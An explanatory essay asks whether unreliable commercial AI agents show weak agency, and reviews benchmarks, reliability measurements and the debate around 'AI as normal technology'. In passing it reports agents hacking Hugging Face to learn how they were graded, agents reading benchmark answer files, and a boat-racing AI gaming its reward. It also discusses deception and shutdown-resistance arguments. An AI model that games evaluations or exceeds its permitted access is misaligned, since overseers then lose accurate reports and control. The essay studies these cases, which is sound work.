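# Do unreliable commercial AI agents show that AI systems have only weak agency?

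## What commercial AI agents are and why their goals are disputed

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a software tool, receives the result and continues until the task ends. Companies sell agents that write computer code, browse the web, answer customers and do office work. An agent can take actions that an ordinary chatbot can only explain, such as canceling a flight.

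Agents also fail often enough that the businesses using them usually have people check the work. Researchers now cite these failures in an older argument about whether AI systems pursue goals, and how dangerous they would be if they did. Some think the failures show that present systems have only weak agency, meaning that they pursue any goals briefly, lose them easily, or keep them only with outside correction. Others answer that the failures are quickly becoming rarer, or that a system that often fails can still have a goal.

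Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate these systems, note that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in incompatible ways since the 1970s. Companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, contrasts such agents with workflows, where a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one. Some of Anthropic's customers use the word "agent" for both.

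### One task through the loop

Airline customer service is a common test for agents, and it shows the loop well. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published the full instructions for the agent of an imaginary airline. To cancel a booking, the agent must obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation number and the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a person. Otherwise it may cancel when at least one of these conditions holds:

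- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

Suppose a customer writes that her plans have changed and she wants to cancel an economy ticket. The software around the model, called the scaffold, does much of what follows.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which is the text the model works from. It contains the airline's rules, a description of each available tool and the customer's message.
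2. The model produces a question asking for her user ID and reservation number. The scaffold passes it on and waits.
3. She replies. The scaffold adds her answer to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the output is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a function, get_reservation_details, and gives the reservation number. The model cannot touch the database itself. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the prompt.
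4. The record shows that she bought the ticket this morning, so the 24-hour condition holds. The model writes out what it is about to do and asks her to confirm, as the rules require before any change to a booking.
5. She agrees. The model produces a second tool call, cancel_reservation, and the scaffold carries it out. Only now has anything in the world changed.
6. The scaffold returns the result, and the model writes a closing message: the refund will arrive in five to seven business days. The loop stops there unless she writes again.

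If she instead bought the ticket three days ago and has no insurance, the agent should refuse to cancel, but the booking system won't make it refuse. The instructions include a warning that the software does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent has to check them before it calls the function. If the model doesn't compare two dates, or compares them incorrectly, the cancellation still goes through. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) left such gaps on purpose in *τ-bench*, the earlier version of this test, because airlines give human staff similar freedom.

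### What the scaffold contributes

Coding agents run on the same cycle with different tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness") of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's main tool is the shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a computer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The scaffold gives the model instructions about which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user's permission before running a command. It also controls what the model sees. With every query, Codex resends the whole history, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, and the earlier tool calls and their results. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

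This matters when attributing goals to an agent, because the model keeps the habits it acquired in training from one query to the next but not the particular task. It is still working on the diagram or the refund at step 200 largely because the scaffold has put the request, or a condensed version of it, back into the prompt at each step.

Scaffolds also affect how often an agent succeeds. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model kept making mistakes with file locations after leaving its starting folder. They changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the same model stopped making those mistakes. In the airline test, Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and its success rate fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. An agent's failure is therefore a failure of the model and scaffold together, and it can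 take some work to find out which one caused it.

Most scaffolds also contain a rule for when the agent must stop. Anthropic recommends stopping conditions such as a maximum number of rounds, and Yao and colleagues capped each conversation at 30 agent actions. An agent that stops at such a limit has not necessarily abandoned the task.

### How benchmarks score an agent

Most published figures about agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script, which the researchers wrote so that the rules allow exactly one correct outcome. At the end, a program checks that the airline's database matches that outcome and that the agent told the customer every necessary fact. The agent passes if both checks succeed, however the conversation went.

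The method is inexpensive to run and leaves little to opinion, but it misses some rule violations. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass even if it broke the rules by skipping the customer's confirmation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline test, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but records the verdict without counting it in the score. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured a 40 percent error rate for the customer in the older benchmark's retail tasks, with 12 percent critical errors, so an agent's score there partly reflects the customer's mistakes.

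When Yao and colleagues introduced the airline test in 2024, GPT-4o passed 35.2 percent of the tasks, the best result of the twelve models they tried. A year later, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the same test, using one general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 percent and GPT-5, at a medium setting, 30 percent. Those models are now more than a year old, and the two studies used different scaffolds, so the figures are not a guide to what a customer can buy today. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) is harder because the language model under test has to build the airline agent, which the benchmark then scores on 50 cases.

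### The market in late 2026

In its guide, Anthropic singles out two uses for agents, customer support and coding, because people can tell whether the agent succeeded. Code passes or fails its automated tests, and a support request is either resolved or not. Several vendors of support agents charge only for the cases their agents resolve. A coding agent can also use the test results to correct its work as it goes. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, describes agents that run the code they have just written, fix the errors, examine existing programs and try experiments. He calls them "brute force tools" for problems that a programmer can reduce to a clear goal.

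By autumn 2025, businesses had begun handing whole tasks to AI systems. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 Economic Index that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface showed automation patterns, compared with about half of use in its chat application. Coding made up much of the use in both.

More recently, the business-software company Salesforce (2026) has advertised "Agents that resolve work end-to-end." Its agents and other AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter it reported on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), up from a comparable figure of 4 billion the quarter before, according to Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that Salesforce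 has bought the customer-service company Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. He also reports a new plugin that connects Salesforce's software to OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots. Agents also use Salesforce's applications, and in August the company's chief executive told investors that this use had risen sixfold, according to Millward's *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (2026).

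These task counts measure use, and a failed task may count as much as a successful one. They do show that customers keep giving agents work. Faisal notes that Salesforce introduced the task count in place of the revenue figure for its agent platform, which it had published in each of the previous four quarters. Prices that depend on results are better evidence of quality, since the seller loses money when the agent fails. Knight (2026), in *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026*, describes Salesforce tying its pricing to business outcomes.

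### Why anyone cares whether agents have goals

The question of whether AI agents "really" have goals comes from the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that wants its refunds processed correctly has little need to answer it. The standard argument for catastrophe starts from the idea that money, computing power, influence, and staying switched on long enough to finish are useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Even a system whose only aim was to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computers. So a very capable system that pursued a goal steadily would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody had asked it to seek power. If the goal was also the wrong one, the system would have reason to stop people from correcting it. Wrong goals can arise by accident,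 because developers train many systems by rewarding behavior and can easily reward the wrong thing. One system, meant to win a boat-racing video game, was rewarded for points and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with that kind of fault might win a conflict with the people who built it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) observe that this reasoning assumes AI systems will have goals and the ability to pursue them. They report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the researcher Eric Drexler disagree on this point. Carlsmith argues that goal pursuit is so useful for complicated work that developers will build it in deliberately, or training will produce it unintentionally. Drexler replies that engineers can and should build advanced AI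 without goals of the relevant kind.

Language models first learn by imitating human writing, and AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that they do not look like maximizers, systems that push a single objective as far as it will go. It warns that this could change, because developers now also train models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check, and imitation has less influence on that training.

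### The dispute over commercial agents

When companies began selling agents, both camps had something to point to.

One side holds that commercial agents are enough to show that goal-directed AI, meaning AI that uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, already exists. These systems accept an objective, work out the steps, act on databases and computers, respond to what happens and keep going until they finish. Customers pay for them because this is useful, which is roughly what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument.

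The other side points to how the products behave in use. The agents break rules in their instructions, drop part of a request, and need a person to catch the error. On this view, a system with coherent goals, whose actions across different situations all fit one stable set of aims, ought to do better, so the failures suggest that the kind of system the risk argument describes does not exist yet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt the catastrophe argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, but for different reasons, chiefly the slow spread of new technology and people's continued control over it.

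Both inferences are too quick. OpenAI's definition of an agent requires independence in completing a task, and a system could meet it without caring, in any sense, about anything beyond the current prompt. The same mistake can also have different causes. When the agent cancels the three-day-old ticket, the airline's database looks the same whatever the reason. The agent may have miscalculated the date or lost track of the rule in a long conversation. Or training may have left it with a stronger pull toward pleasing the customer than toward obeying the airline, in which case it pursued the wrong goal quite effectively.

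## The argument from unreliable agents to weak agency

A single wrongly canceled ticket cannot show that an agent has weak agency, because several different faults would produce the same mistake. The skeptical argument relies on the overall record instead. Companies have strong commercial reasons to sell agents that finish what they start, and their customers still find that the agents fail and need checking. In full, the argument has four premises:

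1. The AI agents that companies sell are unreliable. They fail at tasks that they complete on other occasions, and users cannot easily tell in advance when this will happen.
2. The agents do useful work only under heavy supervision, with people checking results and correcting mistakes.
3. Weak agency is the best explanation of these facts.
4. Commercial deployment is a fair test of what the systems are, since buyers want agents that pursue a task to its end and sellers would supply them if they could.

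The descriptive conclusion is that current systems have weak agency. Skeptics can then add the strategic conclusion that arguments for catastrophic risk deserve less weight now if they assume AI systems with coherent goals.

### What each step needs

Premises 1 and 2 describe behavior, and someone could accept both without concluding anything about goals. A new employee whose work needs checking, for example, may be very determined to do it well. The step from behavior to agency depends on premise 3, which is an inference to the best explanation, meaning that one accepts the account that best explains the facts. One must therefore compare weak goals with other possible causes of failure, such as a missing skill or unclear instructions. If agents with steady goals and poor skills would fail about as often as agents with weak goals, one cannot tell them apart by failure rate alone.

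Supervision could be more direct evidence of weak agency than failure is, because weak agency partly means depending on outside correction. An agent that people must keep steering back to its task fits this description well. But companies also supervise for other reasons. A bank may require a second signature on large payments even if the first signer is conscientious. Similarly, a company may check an agent's refunds because each error costs money, or because its managers have not used the product long enough to trust it.

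Premise 4 extends the conclusion from the products to the systems behind them. Without it, the record shows at most that language models have weak agency when a vendor puts them in a restrictive scaffold and gives them office work. Some of those restrictions can look like weak agency even though people imposed them, such as the rule that the airline agent must ask before it changes a booking.

To reach the strategic conclusion, skeptics need two assumptions besides the descriptive conclusion. The first is that the risk in question depends on coherent goals, which is true of the argument from instrumental convergence but not of the fear that a terrorist will use a model to design a pathogen. The second is that the weakness of today's systems is evidence about the systems that might be dangerous. The catastrophe argument is about what would happen if a very capable system had steady goals,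 so the absence of such a system today does not refute it. The absence does make the danger less immediate, and it counts somewhat against Carlsmith's expectation that goal pursuit will come with the ability to do complicated work. But these are reasons to give the risk argument less weight only while agents stay weak.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, does not argue that unreliable agents have weak or missing goals, though it is natural to associate that argument with them. The argument is a reconstruction from material in the essay, some of which counts against it.

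The essay describes AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of." It calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so AI could still have very large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither currently accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. This is the closest they come to the descriptive conclusion, and they support it mainly with the history of how technologies spread. They say little about what happens inside an agent while it works.

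They do accept premise 1, and call the "capability-reliability gap" a major barrier to building useful agents. They attribute the gap to agents' limited opportunity to practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let the cars make mistakes on the road. Booking travel and serving customers are much less dangerous than driving, but errors still do enough harm that agents cannot simply learn on the job. This explanation competes with premise 3, because an agent with little practice could be unreliable however firmly it held its goal.

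Human supervision plays a different role in the essay than in premise 2. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power belongs to both the system and its environment, and that people control the environment.

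The controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose come largely from older fields of engineering. Auditors would examine a system before release and periodically afterward. Monitoring software would call in a person when the system behaved unexpectedly, circuit breakers would halt it if it crossed a set threshold, and it would have access only to the data and tools its task required. They don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that in most settings, either that person ends up approving actions without scrutiny or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They still expect markets to encourage good control, since poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense." These controls are meant for systems far more advanced than those of 2025, and they would be just as sensible if those systems pursued goals well. The essay therefore doesn't support treating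 supervision as a sign of weak agency.

Premise 4 partly resembles what the essay says about benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of test takers on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence of whether it could practice law. They write that the only sure way to measure how useful an application would be is to build it and have professionals try it in realistic conditions. By that reasoning, real use is a fair test of usefulness. But a product could fail the test because it is slow, expensive or poorly suited to how an office works, and such a failure wouldn't show anything about its goals.

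The essay's discussion of catastrophic risk rests on similar grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider. They call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero. For example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Its course was already determined, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation would probably not remove that uncertainty.

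Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophe scenario mainly because organizations adopt technology cautiously. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision. A deceptive system might pass these early tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can look inside the system and use better AI to help detect deception.

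Narayanan and Kapoor do connect ineffectiveness with safety in one remark. Discussing programs like the boat racer that circled for points, they say that agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. This is awkward for premise 3, though a skeptic about agency might want to quote it, because it implies that agents are ineffective when they single-mindedly pursue one objective. If agents with one fixed goal tend to fail at real work, such failure cannot show that an agent lacks a fixed goal.

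### How the position has changed

Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced their thesis to the claim that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI capability from its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to influence the result. They argued that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, that it can't remove them by improving its own design, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They also said that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, and agreed that it was a very weak claim.

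By July 2026 the claim about self-improvement had become more cautious. The guide had said the framework would survive self-improvement, but in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) treated self-improvement as something that could end the framework's usefulness. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems. He added that he was not very worried about this, and that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI with the industrial revolution.

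Narayanan and Kapoor were also publishing work on particular kinds of agent. In February 2026 they released a study of agent reliability with Stephan Rabanser. Their essay on software engineers followed in June, and their test of agents on open-ended AI research in August. These works are more directly relevant to premises 1 and 2 than the framework is.

A later series of incidents fit poorly with the picture of agents that give up too easily. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many people in AI safety saw such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Kapoor and Narayanan did not dismiss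 the incidents as the blunders of a weak technology, but offered what they called a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

In October, Narayanan discussed the framework on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast. The episode's title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), matches the 2025 essay's central distinction. The host asked whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something closer to earlier revolutionary technologies. That question is much broader than whether agents hold on to their goals. A person could think AI is closer to earlier technologies and also think that agents hold on to their goals very well.

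The fullest recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a research organization called STABL in November. It charts opinions about AI by how seriously people take the technology's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. STABL aims to take both seriously. Its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They count alignment as one of several defenses against AI risks and want society's resilience, the most neglected of those defenses, to become central.

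Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks." A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check, such as code with automated tests. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what would count as success and when to change course. This gap may support premise 3 better than a general failure rate does, because choosing and revising aims is closer to agency than calculating a date correctly. Kapoor and colleagues instead use the gap as a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research.

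### Other skeptics, other grounds

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) reject the picture of AI systems with goals of their own more bluntly than Narayanan and Kapoor do, though their case doesn't depend on failing products either. Writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they trace the picture to 1990s science fiction, especially to Vernor Vinge, whose stories and essays described machines that become superintelligent and acquire their own interests. They call it "a scandal that this dream of the ’90s is still alive" and influencing debate. They see large language models as very good statistical models of human language, which people can rig up to produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning.

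Their argument concerns what language models are and where the fear of them came from. It would stand even if customer-service agents were perfectly reliable, since a statistical model of language could in principle process every refund correctly. Because the argument does not depend on reliability, it is also less useful as evidence about agency. Calling a system a statistical model describes how it produces text, but does not settle whether the system, running in a loop with tools, steadily brings about one outcome.

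Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is concerned with regulation and argues that misleading metaphors about AI distort people's understanding and misdirect law and policy. He was writing in September, after the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He groups the "panic over rogue synthetic minds" with utopian hype about AI. Even if he is right that "rogue mind" is a bad description of an agent that breaks into another company's computers, the break-in still needs an explanation.

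Skeptics about rogue machines do not always think the risk is low. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) warn that AI systems "still pose risks." The strategic conclusion would follow from their position only with an argument that the remaining risks are small or of a different kind.

### The general reply

The most direct response to the 2025 essay is a blog post, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). It accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about reliability and slow adoption, but denies that this makes AI normal. It treats slow adoption as evidence about institutions, not about the AI they are adopting. Although the post doesn't discuss weak agency, this point is a good objection to premise 4. If a hospital or bank restricts what its agents may do, the agents' record partly reflects the institution's caution.

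The author also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to compare AI with technologies such as electricity. Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, but AI can do some of the thinking. The post's example is chess. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and for years afterward he maintained that a person and a computer playing together could beat the best computer alone. According to the post, the person no longer added anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history but think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. They expect people working with AI to remain a match for AI alone in most fields. If most fields instead followed the pattern of chess, heavy supervision would be temporary, and premise 2 would be little evidence about later systems.

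The post argues that an AI system without wants could still act as though it had them. In its imaginary example, somebody asks for coffee and the system starts a coffee business to supply it. The author says that today's systems already behave as if they had wants, but the post gives little evidence for this. Its one real case of an agent with an extreme goal is ChaosGPT, which an anonymous developer instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT was basically harmless. It had a clear goal but very little ability to achieve it, so its failure is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with the same instructions.

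The post also argues that errors may not keep dangerous systems off the market. AI companies are racing one another, and a company that believes it must get ahead may accept more errors to move faster. A system that seldom fails could also do enormous damage in a single failure. The catastrophe the author considers most concrete is an engineered pathogen, which would require a person to misuse AI but would not require the AI to act independently. That danger would remain even if AI systems had only weak agency.

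Some of the reply is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to the post, both predictions are already failing. But the Forecasting Research Institute figures it cites put language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters, with equality projected for mid-2027. Its main evidence on persuasion is an experiment in which GPT-4 won most debates against people when it had personal information about them. Losing a debate does the loser little harm, so the experiment does not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

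Not everyone who rejects the "normal technology" label thinks that goals are the main issue. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, argues that the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, and do it better. It says that whether AI has "aligned goals / motivations" may be important but isn't what makes AI different from earlier technologies. On this view, both sides of the best-known dispute could agree completely about agency and still disagree about whether AI is a normal technology.

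Narayanan and Kapoor had answered much of this before the replies appeared. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and some of them concluded that AI was a normal technology after all. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in a section heading of the September guide that readers won over by the disappointment possibly "don't quite understand the thesis." The thesis concerns what happens between a capability and its effects, so how capable a model is doesn't count as evidence either way. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore predict rapid progress in November 2026 without giving up any part of the thesis.

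This is a good defense of their framework, but someone who argues from unreliable agents to weak agency can't use it, because that argument does depend on how well the agents perform. If the agents become dependable enough to work unsupervised, premises 1 and 2 will be false, and there will be nothing left for weak agency to explain.

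## Reliability and how it differs from capability

According to Premise 1, commercial agents fail at tasks that they complete on other occasions, and users cannot easily tell in advance when this will happen. Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, which measures capability and can't confirm either claim. An agent with 70 percent accuracy on an airline's requests may handle the same 70 percent correctly every time, so the airline can learn which requests to give to its staff. Or it may have a 70 percent chance of handling each request correctly, and then somebody has to check them all.

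Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The study, which Narayanan co-wrote, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The February preprint had fewer recent models and a mistake in one of its main formulas, but in both versions accuracy rose quickly and reliability rose only a little.

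### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve scores. They took the four categories from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when given the same task again. The most important score, outcome consistency, concerns whether the agent succeeds each time. Other scores compare the kinds of action it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. An order-processing agent may complete every order even if it sometimes charges the customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after. But if something interrupts it halfway, the company can't be sure what it has already done.

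Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a tool that briefly stops responding, a database that returns its columns in a new order, or a customer who writes "please end my plan" instead of "I want to cancel my subscription."

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. It has good discrimination if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its reports don't help users choose which answers to check. A third score, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

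In the study, safety means only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious those violations are. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do well on all four dimensions of reliability and still pursue goals its user doesn't want.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or what conditions it should tolerate. Under their own definition, even an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. They accept this because they want to separate how often an agent fails from the way it fails.

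### The tests

The study uses two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, consists of questions that people typically answer correctly more than 90 percent of the time but require an agent to browse the web, open files or run code. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one.

The other benchmark is the airline test from τ-bench, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 after Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24 (*SABER*, 2025). According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline test, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail such a task every time.

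Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero where possible, to make its choice of words less random. Small differences between runs remain at that setting because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on their load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users change the temperature, so the researchers ran them with their normal settings.

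The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five casual versions, with typos and abbreviations. One question about France became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In other runs, the software made 20 percent of tool calls go wrong, usually by imitating a timeout or a server error. In others, it renamed data fields and changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM." After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked transcripts of the agents' work for violations, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount.

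For the final version, the researchers also repaired their GAIA scaffold, as described on the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The correct answers had been in a folder that the agent could open, and some agents had gone to websites that hold copies of the benchmark. A missing piece of software had also made the agent fail every task involving an Excel file. That fault would have lowered accuracy but raised consistency, since the agent failed those tasks every time.

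### Measuring consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at one task. Its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and its outcome consistency is the average of this number over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If it succeeds on four attempts out of five, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.36.

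Two agents can both have 50 percent accuracy but different scores. Suppose one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others. Its *p* is either 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. If the other is equally likely to succeed or fail on each task, *p* is 0.5 throughout and its true score is 0.

With only five attempts, an agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, would get an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0. This is because five tosses cannot split evenly, and about one time in sixteen they all come out the same. The published scores therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, especially the least consistent ones.

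The preprint's formula made agents look much less consistent than they were. It used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a large population from a small sample and is always too big for this purpose. Every task with mixed results scored below zero, and the program rounded the score up to zero, so four successes out of five counted as no better than a coin toss. Four readers noticed the mistake independently. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the preprint, had reported outcome consistency between 30 and 75 percent. In the corrected results on the dashboard, the 15 agents range from 55 to 87 percent, though some of the models are different.

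Inconsistency matters more in some jobs than in others. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can run automated tests on five versions of a program and keep one that passes. When an airline handles the same request from five customers, the lower figure applies because every attempt affects a customer.

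### What the study found

The table shows three models' scores on the corrected airline test, taken from Princeton University's dashboard pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, inexpensive model, so it doesn't represent the best of its time.

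| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
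| Tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

Accuracy and reliability are measured on scales that work differently, so their rates of improvement are hard to compare. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already close to its maximum for Claude 3 Haiku and had almost no room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how much of each measure's shortfall from a perfect score disappeared. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the shortfall in reliability on the airline test fell from 0.30 to 0.11, or by 63 percent, while the failure rate, which is the shortfall in accuracy, fell by 74 percent. On this measure, reliability improved only slightly less than accuracy.

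Results on GAIA give more support to the study's conclusion. The least accurate of the 15 agents answered 12.9 percent of the questions correctly and had a reliability score of 0.69, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8 percent correctly but had a reliability score of only 0.79, according to the university's *Agent* page for that model. Its failure rate was less than half that of the least accurate agent, but its shortfall from perfect reliability was only about a third smaller. The dashboard also shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior may be easier in the airline test, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, than on the open web.

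Consistency has improved the least. On GAIA, the most and least accurate agents had the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways of solving a problem and does not always choose the same one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on the airline test, about what an agent would score if its result never varied on four tasks out of five and it had an even chance of succeeding on the rest. These results are good evidence for the first complaint in premise 1.

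Agents also chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. For GPT-5.5 on the airline test, the similarity between runs was 0.88 for the kinds of action and 0.82 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the varying order to limits in planning, but an agent that consistently pursues the same goal could also vary the order of its actions.

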